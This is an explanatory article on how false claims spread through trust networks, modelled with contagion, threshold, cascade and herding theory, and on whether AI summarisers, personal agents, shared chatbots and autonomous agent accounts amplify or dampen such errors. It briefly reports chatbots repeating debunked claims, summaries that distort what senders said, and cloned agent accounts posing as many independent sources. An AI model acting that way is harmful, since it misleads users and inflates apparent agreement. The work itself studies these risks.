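# AI assistants in trust networks and the spread of false beliefs

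## Trust networks and the place of an AI assistant in them

AI assistants are programs built on language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. People use them to look things up, condense long message threads and draft replies, and some assistants now read and send messages without anyone approving each one. Much of this happens within relationships that predate the assistant, such as those in a family chat, a team at work or a circle of friends. People learn most of what they believe through such relationships, as the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall point out in Scientific American's *How Misinformation Spreads—and Why We Trust It*.

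The tomato hornworm, a large caterpillar that spread through the northeastern United States in the 1800s, is an example of how trust can spread a false belief. In 1869 newspapers reported that it had killed a girl, and a physician called it as poisonous as a rattlesnake. Entomologists had known for decades that it was harmless, but readers who trusted the newspapers, and neighbours who trusted those readers, ended up with a false belief. An AI assistant in such a network could make these errors larger or smaller. The outcome may depend on who talks to whom and on what the assistant does with the information it receives.

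### Eight people and one false claim

For example, eight people might hear the false claim that a glass of beetroot juice every morning can replace blood-pressure tablets. Ana's friends are Ben, Chloe, Dev and Elif, some of whom also know each other. Ana works with Farid, Farid works with Grace, and Grace works with Hugo. Ben and Hugo went to school together and still write to each other.

| Person | Contacts | Degree |
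|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben, Chloe, Dev, Elif, Farid | 5 |
| Ben | Ana, Chloe, Hugo | 3 |
| Chloe | Ana, Ben, Dev | 3 |
| Dev | Ana, Chloe, Elif | 3 |
| Elif | Ana, Dev | 2 |
| Farid | Ana, Grace | 2 |
| Grace | Farid, Hugo | 2 |
| Hugo | Ben, Grace | 2 |

Each person is a node, and a link (also "edge" or "tie") joins two people who exchange information. A node's degree is its number of contacts. Ana is the hub, a node with far more contacts than most. Anyone who passes a message on, unchanged or reworded, is a relay.

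In a trust network every link also has a weight, which measures how much the receiver relies on the sender. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, arrange these weights in a grid with one row per person, and each row adds up to 1. Chloe's row might give 0.5 to Ana, 0.2 to Ben, 0.1 to Dev and the remaining 0.2 to her own earlier opinion. Two people need not give each other the same weight. Ana, who hears from five people, may give Chloe only 0.1. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, use the same kind of grid but describe the entries as shares of attention, and they add the fraction of each person's information that comes from AI. Attention can differ from trust, since someone may read everything a cousin posts and believe none of it.

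Clustering measures how often two of a node's contacts are also contacts of each other. Ana's five contacts form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. Three of those pairs know each other (Ben and Chloe, Chloe and Dev, Dev and Elif), so Ana's clustering coefficient is 3/10, or 0.3. Grace's is 0 because Farid and Hugo don't know each other.

The link between Ben and Hugo is a long tie. They share no contacts, and without that link a message from Ben would need four steps to reach Hugo, through Ana, Farid and Grace.

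### Believing, sharing and acting

Suppose Ben forwards the claim to Chloe. She may believe it, send it on, or stop taking her tablets. Any of these can happen without the others, and studies differ in which one they measure.

People share things they would not endorse. Participants in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* were willing to share false headlines that they would apparently have recognised as false if asked. Rating the accuracy of one unrelated headline beforehand nearly tripled the gap between their sharing of true and false headlines. Inattention is one reason, and a sense of duty is another. The adults of low socioeconomic status in *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (2025) forwarded warnings about scams and physical dangers because they felt a duty to protect others, which they put ahead of being certain that the warnings were true. Belief still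 affects sharing to some extent. Chinese readers in *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* were more willing to share the specific debunked claims they had misjudged, although the questions about truth may have made them more careful.

Belief and behaviour are only weakly correlated. According to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, the average correlation is 0.17, so belief accounts for about 3% of the variation in what people do. The review *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia* describes a randomised experiment in which a correction improved people's accuracy but did not measurably shift their vaccine attitudes or intentions.

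Small effects can matter across a whole population. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, cites data from 166 countries in which each extra point on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation was associated with a drop of two percentage points in the average vaccination rate. This is a correlation, and the statement notes that few reports on health misinformation measure real behaviour directly. Researchers studying AI agents (language models that read, decide and send messages by themselves) mostly have text as evidence. Forwarding the beetroot claim doesn't show what an agent would answer if Chloe asked whether the claim is true.

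### Simple and complex contagion

Models of how beliefs spread borrow the word "contagion" from the study of disease. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) classify contagions by how many sources a person needs. One source is enough for a simple contagion, such as a football score, which people repeat without checking with anyone else. A complex contagion needs confirmation from two or more people. A bizarre urban legend is a typical example, because a story seems less likely to be one person's invention when several people tell it. A person's adoption threshold is the number of contacts who must hold a claim before that person accepts it.

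Centola and Macy distinguish sources from exposures. If each exposure to a disease infects with probability *P*, the chance of infection after *E* exposures is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*E*, and the exposures can all come from one carrier. A complex contagion requires exposure to more than one source, and ten messages from one person still count as one source.

If the claim starts with Ana and spreads through the eight people as a simple contagion, her five contacts have it after one step. After two steps, Ben has passed it to Hugo and Farid has passed it to Grace. Now suppose everyone needs two believing contacts, and the claim starts with both Ana and Ben. Chloe hears it from both and accepts it. Dev then accepts it after hearing it from Ana and Chloe, and Elif after hearing it from Ana and Dev. The claim stops there because Farid hears it only from Ana and Hugo only from Ben. It spread through the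 closed triangles among the friends but not through the long tie, which would have been enough to pass on a football score.

Centola and Macy argue that long ties are too narrow for complex contagions, which need several parallel links between two groups. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) also says that long ties "may hinder" complex contagions. However, *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long ties speed up complex contagions too if people occasionally adopt with less confirmation than their threshold requires. Threshold models also show when a few initial believers can set off a cascade through a large part of a network.

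The same claim may belong to both types. Chloe risks nothing by forwarding the beetroot message with "have you seen this?", so one source may be enough. Giving up her tablets is risky, so she would probably want to hear the claim from more than one person first. A study that counts forwards and a study that counts beliefs could therefore reach different conclusions about which networks are dangerous, and both could be correct.

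### What counts as making an error larger

Collective error is how far a group's beliefs end up from the truth, or from what its pooled evidence supports. Acemoglu and colleagues measure it against the pooled evidence. In their model, each person starts with one independent and equally good piece of evidence, and the "learning gap" is the distance between the plain average of these and the belief the group finally settles on. They compute the gap for the same network with and without an AI system. An assistant amplifies error if it widens the gap and dampens error if it narrows it.

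Suppose the evidence held by the eight, properly pooled, supports a 10% chance that the juice works, but after talking among themselves they put it at 40%, an error of 30 points. If they would settle at 60% with an assistant, the assistant has amplified their error to 50 points. If they would settle at 35%, it has dampened their error to 25 points, though they are still badly wrong.

The choice of benchmark matters when the evidence is misleading. A few chance recoveries among juice drinkers could mislead all eight, and a group that pooled this evidence perfectly would have no learning gap but still hold a false belief. Bos and Bosi instead measure distance from the truth. They also use "amplify" in a different sense, holding the AI's errors fixed and asking whether transmission between people enlarges them.

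Outside a model, the network without AI is hard to observe. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) ask "relative to what baseline, for whom" AI advice makes things better or worse. A wrong answer from an assistant does not by itself show that the assistant amplified false beliefs, since the person might otherwise have asked Ben.

True claims can spread through the same trust network as false ones, so wide spread is not an error in itself. If Ana asks her pharmacist and forwards the reply, the reply travels over the same links and with the same trust weights as the claim did. O'Connor and Weatherall write in Scientific American that people build knowledge using the same social trust and conformism that propagandists exploit. An assistant that cut the reach of the false claim from six people to three, and the reach of the pharmacist's reply from six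 to none, could easily leave the group worse off. Measuring how far a false claim travelled is therefore of little use without also measuring how far true ones did.

### Four places for an assistant

An assistant is least conspicuous on a single link, where it acts as a filter by summarising what one person sent to another. WhatsApp introduced such a feature in 2025, optional and off by default. According to WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025), nobody else in the chat can see that a member has used it. Suppose Ben writes to Chloe that a man at his gym swears by beetroot juice and that it sounds dubious to him. A summary that reads "Ben says beetroot juice can replace blood-pressure tablets" gives Chloe an endorsement that Ben never made, and she will trust it as much as she trusts Ben. Omissions can also do harm. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite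 Memory* (2026) reports a test in which 19 of 20 AI summaries of a clip of a car hitting a pedestrian left out the collision.

Ben cannot correct a summary that he never sees. In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), Abbaschian cites a figure that people in conversation stop to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, and argues that AI systems between them remove many of the chances to do so. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) describes a case in which the chance remained. An older woman saw that an AI summary of her week, meant for her son, reported a nap on Monday, and she wrote to him that she had been at the doctor's. A filter can also reduce error, by keeping Ben's doubt in view where a hurried reader would have skipped it, or by adding that doctors advise otherwise. Either effect is small on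 one link, but the same product may sit on millions of links and make the same kind of mistake on all of them.

A personal agent also sends and receives messages for its owner. Microsoft already has a live platform where such agents talk to each other. *TopoClaw* (2026) proposes a design in which an agent joins a graph of people and trust links as its owner's "digital twin" and inherits the owner's contacts. If Ana's agent accepts the beetroot claim, five people may hear it on Ana's authority, though she may never have read it. *TopoClaw* labels each message with the owner's verified identity, the particular agent and the role in which it acts. Farid could then see that an agent wrote the message and ask Ana whether she stands by it, but the label also gives the message the benefit of her reputation. An agent could also reduce the spread of false claims by checking every incoming health claim,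 which Ana would hardly do, and holding back those that fail. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, expect the behavior of groups with such proxies to depend on how the proxies connect to one another and how faithfully each represents its person.

If all eight people consult the same system, it becomes a shared assistant, a hub whose degree of eight is higher than Ana's. It can give them expertise that none of them has, and its correct answers reach people whom the pharmacist's reply would miss. Its mistakes also reach all eight people. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots repeated false claims then circulating online, some even after the charity had published corrections.

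Shared mistakes, or correlated errors, need separate attention because they can become more likely even as the average error rate falls. Suppose each of the eight people, judging alone, is wrong 30% of the time, and the assistant is wrong 10% of the time. If everyone adopts the assistant's answer, the average share of people in error falls from 30% to 10%, which is dampening. But the chance that all eight are wrong together rises from about 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 10, and in those cases nobody is left to object. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence, because if Ana and Ben both got the claim from the assistant, Chloe counts one source as two. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for AI labels on news stories, where heavier reliance on the label protects correct verdicts but also makes wrong ones harder to correct.

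Finally, an AI agent can participate independently, with its own account and without speaking for an owner. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) counted 448,238 interactions around 98,569 English-language posts on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and comment. Such agents can keep a falsehood going without ill intent. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) cites a simulation in which false testimony persisted among honest agents after the deceiver left.

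In the network of eight, a single such account could remove the barrier that stopped the complex contagion. If it is linked to Farid and Grace and repeats the beetroot claim, Farid has two sources, Ana and the agent. Grace then has Farid and the agent, Hugo has Ben and Grace, and all eight believe. An account that sides with the pharmacist could hinder the claim's spread, at least if people go by the share of their contacts who believe it, because the account lowers that share for everyone it reaches. Hemmatian and colleagues offer some hope with a line of simulations in which networks of language-model agents tended to converge on the accurate answer until the experimenters gave them a confirmation bias. They also warn that operators can copy an agent at will. Farid may mistake twenty accounts that run on one model for twenty people who agree.

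## Threshold models of how a claim spreads

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes. The same measure applies to a claim that people accept from a single source. It is the number of people each believer tells, multiplied by the chance that each of them accepts the claim. If everyone has four contacts, a new believer has three left to tell, because the claim came from the fourth. With a 20% chance of acceptance, the reproduction number is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Ten new believers convince about six people, those six convince three or four, and the claim dies out with about 25 believers in all. With a 40% chance, the reproduction number is 1.2, and each round of new believers is a fifth larger than the last until few people are left who haven't heard the claim.

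A claim can spread widely only if each new believer convinces, on average, more than one other person. If everyone has four contacts, a new believer has three left to convince besides the one who passed on the claim, so each must accept it with a probability above 1/3. An assistant that cut this probability from 40% to 30%, perhaps by adding a line of doubt to its summaries, would lower the average to 0.9 and end the spread. A cut from 90% to 80% would have very little effect because the average would still be 2.4.

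When believers keep repeating a claim, it can spread with a lower chance of acceptance each round. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, show that if believers talk for *T* rounds and everyone has *k* contacts, the claim needs an acceptance chance per round of 1 − (1 − 1/(*k* − 1))^(1/*T*) to spread. With four contacts, this is 1/3 for one round, as above, and about 8% for five. An agent that brings up beetroot juice every morning can therefore be much less convincing each time than a friend who mentions it once, and still spread the claim.

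Hubs also have a disproportionate effect on how a claim spreads. A claim can reach a person with *k* contacts through any of *k* links, so it is more likely to reach someone with many contacts, and it can then continue through the other *k* − 1. Among the eight people who heard about beetroot juice, the products *k*(*k* − 1) add up to 46, of which Ana accounts for 20.

### Granovetter's crowds

In a model based on a reproduction number, each hearing is a separate chance to convince someone. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) instead gives each person a threshold, which is the number or share of other people who must adopt something before that person does. His main example is a riot, but he also lists rumours as an application.

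Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first. Two almost identical crowds can therefore behave very differently.

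If *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is at most *x*, and a share *r* has joined so far, the share in the next round is *F*(*r*). The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter tried this with thresholds that follow a bell curve around 25%. As he widened the curve while keeping the average the same, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

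Chance alone can produce such differences. Granovetter calculates that if crowds of 100 form at random in a large city where thresholds are spread evenly, as in the first example, 37% of them will contain no instigator, and another 14% will contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of one. About half of the crowds will therefore end with one rioter or none. So if a claim spreads through one group chat but not another, that doesn't show that the first group is more gullible. Comparing one group that uses an assistant with one that doesn't likewise proves little, and a fair comparison needs many groups of each kind.

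Everyone in these crowds counts equally, but Granovetter also considers a case where friends count double. A person with a threshold of 50% sees 48 of 100 people rioting and stays out. If 20 of the 100 are friends and 15 of those friends are rioting, the perceived share rises to 63/120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. More generally, a node in a trust network accepts a claim when the trust weights of the contacts who believe it add up to at least the node's threshold. *Dual communities in spatial networks* uses nearly the same rule for failures that spread through a grid, except that it divides the sum by the total weight.

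How easily a person is convinced can depend on who makes the claim. Chloe's trust weights were 0.5 for Ana, 0.2 for Ben and 0.1 for Dev. If her threshold is 0.5, Ana can convince her alone, but Ben and Dev together reach only 0.3. Suppose she now gives a shared assistant a weight of 0.5 and halves all her other weights. The assistant can convince her alone, but her three friends together reach only 0.4, so they can't convince her. This protects her from her friends' mistakes but fully exposes her to the assistant's. It also means her friends can't convince her when they are right and the assistant is wrong.

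### Watts's cascade condition

Granovetter's basic crowd has no network, since everyone in it sees everyone else. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) puts the thresholds on a large, sparse network with random links. Each node accepts the claim once a given share of its contacts has accepted it, and never changes back. Watts wanted to know when a single first believer can set off a global cascade, one that reaches a large share of the network.

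In such a network, two contacts of the same believer almost never share another contact. Early on, nearly everyone who hears the claim therefore hears it from a single contact, and the claim can spread only through people who need just one believing contact to adopt it. Watts calls these people vulnerable. If the threshold is a share of a person's contacts, whether the person is vulnerable depends on how many contacts they have. At a threshold of 18%, someone with five contacts is vulnerable, because one contact is 20% of the total, but someone with six is not, because one contact is only about 17%.

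The condition for a global cascade is a reproduction number that counts vulnerable nodes only. Write *P*(*k*) for the share of nodes with degree *k*, *v*(*k*) for the fraction of those that are vulnerable, and *z* for the mean degree. A link from a believer leads to a node of degree *k* with probability *kP*(*k*)/*z*, since a node with more links is at the end of more of them. That node accepts with probability *v*(*k*) and then has *k* − 1 other contacts to tell. Multiplying these and adding over all degrees gives the reproduction number, which exceeds 1 when

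Σ *k*(*k* − 1) *P*(*k*) *v*(*k*) > *z*.

Below that point, the vulnerable nodes form small, separate clusters, and a claim that starts in one of them stays there. Above it, many of the vulnerable nodes join into one cluster that spans the network.

Suppose everyone in a random network has four contacts and needs to hear a claim from two of them before accepting it. Nobody is vulnerable, so the sum is 0 and a single believer convinces no one. If a fraction *q* of the people, chosen at random, are replaced with AI agents that accept a claim after hearing it once, the sum becomes 4 × 3 × *q* = 12*q*, while the mean degree stays at 4. Global cascades become possible when 12*q* > 4, or *q* > 1/3. The claim can start spreading through the agents alone, without convincing anyone who needs two sources. Once it has spread among them, many people have two believing contacts and accept it too, and in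 this network the cascade then continues until practically everyone believes the claim.

A smaller share of agents is not harmless either, because real claims often start in several places at once. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that large cascades occur whatever the threshold if there are enough first believers. For the network with four contacts, the number needed follows from an equation for *x*, the chance that a contact ends up believing. With a share *s* of first believers scattered at random,

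*x* = *s* + (1 − *s*)[*q*(1 − (1 − *x*)³) + (1 − *q*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³)].

The first term in the square brackets is the chance that an agent hears from at least one of its other three contacts, and the second is the chance that a person hears from at least two. The claim takes over when *s* exceeds ((1 − 3*q*)/(3 − 3*q*))².

| Share of agents that need one source | Reproduction number | First believers needed for the claim to take over |
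|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 11.1% of the network |
| 10% | 0.3 | 6.7% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8% |
| 30% | 0.9 | 0.2% |
| Above 33.3% | Above 1 | A single one can be enough |

When agents make up 30% of the network, the number of first believers needed for a claim to spread falls about fiftyfold. A test that plants the claim with only one person would still show nothing alarming.

The threshold of 1/3 also assumes that agents have the same number of contacts as people. If each agent has ten contacts while people still have four, the sum becomes 90*q* and the mean degree 4 + 6*q*, so the condition holds when *q* is above 1/21, or just under 5%. The condition is harder to meet if agents sometimes reject a claim or require a second source. Tests are needed to find out how many contacts must pass on a claim before real AI agents accept it.

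Networks that are only just vulnerable to global cascades are hard to recognise. In one set of simulations, on networks of 1,000 nodes with about six contacts each, Watts found a single cascade that covered the whole network in 1,000 attempts, while the others stayed small. Nothing about its starting point distinguished it beforehand. A long record of false claims that died out is therefore weak evidence that the next one will.

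Watts found that cascades become possible in more networks when thresholds vary more from agent to agent around the same average. Mixing very credulous agents with very sceptical ones could therefore be riskier than giving all of them the average threshold. He also found that a cascade is less likely to start from a randomly chosen agent when the number of contacts varies more between agents, because a hub whose threshold is a share of its contacts needs many of them to believe the claim before it does.

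A hub is dangerous when the claim starts there. If the large vulnerable cluster contains a fraction *S* of all nodes, a first believer with *k* contacts has at least one contact in it with probability 1 − (1 − *S*)^*k*. With *S* at 1%, that probability is about 4% for someone with four contacts and 98% for a shared assistant with 400 users. The assistant can be the first believer because it can pick up an error from its training data or a web page, not only from its users.

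### Wide bridges

Watts's calculation leaves out closed triangles, in which two of a person's friends also know each other. These are common in friendship networks. They matter little when one source is enough to convince someone, but they help when a person needs to hear a claim from two, because one friend can tell the other and both can then tell that person. Centola and Macy studied triangles on a ring in which everyone knows the four nearest people, two on each side.

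Suppose people are arranged in a ring and each knows the two nearest people on each side. Two neighbours believe a claim, and everyone else accepts it only after hearing it from two contacts. The next person along knows both believers and accepts the claim. The person after that knows the new believer and one of the original two, and accepts it as well. The claim spreads this way in both directions until everyone believes it. On a random network where everyone also has four contacts, the claim can spread only if the first two believers share a contact. With 1,000 people, the chance of that is below 1%, so the claim usually doesn't spread beyond them.

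Centola and Macy explain the difference by the width of a bridge, which is the number of links between two neighbourhoods. On a ring where each person has *k* contacts, a claim that needs *a* sources can only cross a bridge of at least *a*(*a* + 1)/2 links, and the widest bridge has *k*(*k* + 2)/8. With four contacts and two sources, both numbers are 3, so every link is needed, and replacing one with a random long tie can stop the claim at that point. The claim can still arrive from the other side of the ring, but two such breaks protect the people between them. With ten contacts, the widest bridge has 15 links and the claim still needs only 3, so the network can lose many local links before the claim is blocked anywhere. Turning a few of those links into long ties may even speed up the spread.

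The same pattern appeared in simulations on a grid of 40,000 people with eight contacts each. Replacing a few local links with random ones did not speed up claims that people believed only after hearing them from several sources. Replacing more links sped up the claims that needed fairly few sources, but beyond a critical point cascades almost always failed. In networks with a few very large hubs, random links blocked nearly all claims that needed two sources once they made up more than about 0.1% of links, compared with roughly 10% on the regular grid.

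A bridge between groups is effectively narrower when people give less weight to the ties that form it. When Centola and Macy gave random ties half the weight of local ones, even claims that a single close friend could pass on spread much like those that need two sources. *Complex contagions* (2022) points out, however, that wide bridges can span long distances and that social media sites contain many of them. AI agents could create more wide bridges. If five personal agents belong to the same two group chats and all copy a claim from one to the other, the second group sees five apparent sources when there may be only one.

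Clustering therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of contagion, at least when thresholds are strict. It slows simple contagion because many messages reach people who have already heard the claim. In the fake-news simulations in *Cognitive cascades*, simple cascades likewise took much longer on a partly clustered network than on a random one. But when people must hear a claim from two sources before they believe it, the repeated messages convince them. The table shows how far a claim spreads among 1,000 people with four contacts each if it starts with two neighbours.

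| Sources needed | Ring of close contacts | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| One | Everyone believes after about 250 steps | Everyone believes within about ten steps |
| Two | Everyone believes after about 500 steps | Usually only the first two believe |

An agent that lowers everyone's threshold from two sources to one doubles the claim's speed on the ring. On the random network, a claim that had failed to spread now convinces everybody almost at once. That network had been safe because its contacts are scattered, and it becomes the most dangerous one. An assistant that asks for a second source before passing on a claim has the reverse effect, and protects the random network far more than the ring. It would also hold up the pharmacist's correction, unless it accepts a pharmacist as a sufficient source on her own.

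### The dispute over long ties

All of this assumes that nobody accepts a claim when they are one source short of their threshold. Eckles and colleagues (*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, 2024) allow occasional exceptions, which is why long ties speed up complex contagions in their model.

The model starts with a ring and replaces the links to second neighbours with random long ties, while keeping the links between immediate neighbours. A claim can no longer spread along this ring if everyone must hear it from two sources before believing it. If people occasionally believe it after hearing it from only one source, it spreads slowly from neighbour to neighbour and leaves a growing stretch of believers. Once this stretch is slightly longer than the square root of the population, two of the believers' long ties are likely to lead to the same distant person. That person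 then has two sources, and the claim starts spreading from there as well.

A claim can spread faster through the rewired network even if people rarely accept it from one source. In a large population of *n* people with a threshold of two, the chance of accepting from one source needs to be only somewhat above 1/√*n*, which is 0.1% for a million people. In simulations with 1,000 people in the 2019 draft of the study, the rewired network became faster when this chance reached 0.74%. The number of long ties also matters, because the first few only break up local links and slow the claim down.

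Eckles and colleagues then simulated contagion on several hundred real social networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from Facebook at American colleges. Each simulated person always accepted a claim after hearing it from two contacts and had a 5% chance of accepting it after hearing it from one. Moving 10% of the links to random places shortened the average time to reach 90% of people in all five collections of networks. Adding random links also shortened the time more than adding links between friends of friends. The direction of the results stayed the same when they cut the 5% chance to 0.1%. Because the contagion was simulated, the results show what these acceptance rules imply on realistic networks, not which rules people follow.

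Centola and Macy had also tried noisy thresholds and still found that random ties hindered the spread. Eckles and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different assumptions about what people do after accepting a claim. In the earlier simulations, people reconsidered at every step, so someone who had accepted the claim on thin evidence soon dropped it, before the group of believers could grow. In the later simulations, people never or rarely gave up a claim they had accepted. Both assumptions suit some cases. Ben can't take back a message he has forwarded, but he may well stop believing it next week if nobody else mentions it.

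Wan and colleagues tried to settle whether clustered or random networks spread a claim further by making acceptance uncertain on both sides of the threshold. In their model, each contact with a believer convinces a person with probability *p*₁ until that person has met enough different believers, and with probability *p*₂ afterwards. They compared rings, which have clustered ties, with random networks of the same size and degree for all combinations in which *p*₂ is at least *p*₁. Random ties carry a claim to people who haven't heard it, while clustered ties reinforce it by exposing people to several believers. Which network spreads the claim further depends on which effect is larger. For many combinations, everyone in both networks is eventually convinced, but this happens sooner in the random one.

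Clustered networks reached more people, by at least 5% of the population, in at most 22% of the combinations. The 22% figure is for ten contacts each, a threshold of two, and believers who influence others for only one step. It is a share of possible settings, not of real claims. More importantly, clustering gave such an advantage only when *p*₂ was at least 1.9 times *p*₁. In the studies of peer influence that the paper cites, reinforcement rarely more than doubles the chance of adoption. The simulations did not include networks with large hubs, where Centola and Macy had found the strongest effects of random ties.

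A claim spreads better through clustered networks than random ones when almost nobody accepts it from one contact and most people accept it from two. This advantage is also more likely if people have few contacts and believers soon stop spreading the claim. Centola's 2010 experiment, which found that a behaviour spread better through clustered groups, probably came close to these conditions. If believers stay influential indefinitely, almost any chance of accepting the claim from one source is enough for it to spread throughout both kinds of network, and it does so faster in the random one.

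Giving up blood-pressure tablets may meet these conditions, but forwarding the beetroot message does not. An assistant can also move a claim from one case to the other. If it vouches for what Ana says, Chloe is more likely to accept the claim from Ana alone. If it keeps repeating the claim, a single source has more time to persuade her. Either effect can be small and still let the belief, as well as the message, spread through the long tie between Ben and Hugo.

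## Models of learning from other people and from a shared assistant

Threshold models assume people accept a claim once enough of their contacts believe it, but don't explain why a sensible person would do that. The people in these models also have no evidence of their own. In the models from two 1992 papers, each person has a private piece of evidence and can see what others choose.

### Why sensible people follow a crowd

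Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people who choose one after another between two neighbouring restaurants. Before any tips are considered, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable, and 99 of the 100 tips favour B. The one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer that tip from the choice. It cancels out her own tip for B, so she goes by the 51% and picks A too. She would have picked A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. All 100 end up at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

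If the second person had followed her own tip, the third person and everyone after would have chosen B. Banerjee calls the harm she does to the people after her a herd externality. He points out that the group might agree in advance to stop the first few people from seeing each other's choices.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often such herds settle on the wrong answer. Suppose people decide in turn whether beetroot juice can replace their tablets. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and anyone who finds both answers equally likely goes by their own evidence. The first two people's decisions then always reveal their evidence. If they agree, the third person follows them even if their own evidence disagrees, because it is outweighed two to one, and everyone later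 does the same. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

The first two people are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases, the process starts again with the next two. The herd that eventually forms is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. A majority vote among 101 people with the same evidence would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, undecided people toss a coin, which makes early choices harder to interpret and raises the herd's chance of being wrong to about 25%.

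A herd of 100 is no better informed than a herd of three, because everyone after the first agreeing pair only copies. This also makes the herd fragile. If one more piece of contrary evidence becomes public, even of the same 70% quality, the public evidence no longer outweighs the private evidence of the next person who doubts the claim, so she follows her own. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a case where people see each other's evidence as well as their choices. In that case, a long enough run of contrary evidence always corrects a mistaken crowd. An assistant strengthens a herd if it tells Chloe only that "seven people in this chat drink the juice", but it could break the herd by adding that two of them had a reason and the other five copied them.

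A shared assistant can make a group less accurate even if it is more accurate than each of its users. Suppose everyone asks it first and knows that it is right 80% of the time. A user whose own evidence is right 70% of the time should then follow the assistant even when the two disagree. All users therefore give the assistant's answer, and their own evidence never reaches the group. They are wrong 20% of the time, compared with about 16% for the herd that would have formed without the assistant. The assistant improves on that herd only if it is right more than about 84% of the time.

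### Averaging with trust weights

People in these two models reason perfectly about what others must have known. Most network models use a much simpler rule, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their belief with the average of what they and their contacts believed in the round before, using their trust weights:

*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t*).

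Here *p*ᵢ is person *i*'s belief and *T*ᵢⱼ is the trust that *i* places in *j*. The rule is naive because people don't consider whether two contacts are repeating the same source or whether today's message just repeats last week's opinion. If a chain of trust leads from each person to every other and beliefs don't swing back and forth forever, everyone eventually settles on the same belief.

The consensus is a weighted average of what people believed at the start, and each person's weight is their influence. People have more influence when influential people trust them. If each of the eight people in the beetroot example trusts all their contacts equally and ignores their own earlier opinion, a person's influence is proportional to their number of contacts. Ana has 5/22 of the total influence, or 23%, and Grace has 9%, compared with an equal share of 12.5%.

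As Acemoglu and colleagues summarise it, Golub and Jackson's 2010 result is that this kind of averaging brings beliefs in a large network arbitrarily close to the truth as long as influence is sufficiently diffuse. If people's initial errors are independent and have variance σ², the error of the consensus has variance σ² times the sum of the squared influences. With *n* equally influential people this is σ²/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as the network grows. If one person keeps 30% of the influence however many others join, the variance can never fall below 0.09σ². The consensus therefore approaches the truth only if nobody keeps outsized influence as the network grows, and a popular shared assistant is an obvious candidate for such influence.

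### An assistant that learns from its users

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the assistant both advises people and trains on what they believe. Its output *a* follows

*a*(*t* + 1) = ρ*a*(*t*) + (1 − ρ) Σᵢ αᵢ *p*ᵢ(*t*).

The training weights αᵢ add up to 1 and determine how much each person's beliefs count in the training data. The refresh parameter ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a high value means that the assistant changes slowly. People mix its output with what they hear from each other:

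*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t*) + βᵢ *a*(*t*),

where βᵢ is person *i*'s reliance on the assistant. At the start, people talk among themselves for one round while the assistant forms its first answer from their initial beliefs.

In a three-person example, Ida gives herself a trust weight of 0.5 and gives Jan and Kit 0.25 each. Jan and Kit each give 0.5 to Ida and 0.5 to themselves. Ida starts out convinced of a false claim (a belief of 1), and the other two don't believe it at all (0). Without an assistant, all three reach 0.5 after one round of averaging and stay there, because Ida has half of all the influence. Pooling the three starting beliefs equally would give 0.33, so the learning gap is 0.17.

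Now everyone relies on the assistant with β = 0.2, and ρ is 0.5. If the assistant trains on all three people equally, its first answer is 0.33, which is exactly right. In the next round, its influence lowers the people's average belief from 0.5 to 0.47, while training on their beliefs raises its own answer to 0.42. The people and the assistant eventually agree on 0.45. In this example, the consensus equals 5/7 of the people's 0.5 plus 2/7 of the assistant's first answer. The table adds an assistant that updates more slowly, with ρ = 0.9.

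| Whose beliefs the assistant trains on | Consensus, ρ = 0.5 | Consensus, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All three equally | 0.45 | 0.39 |
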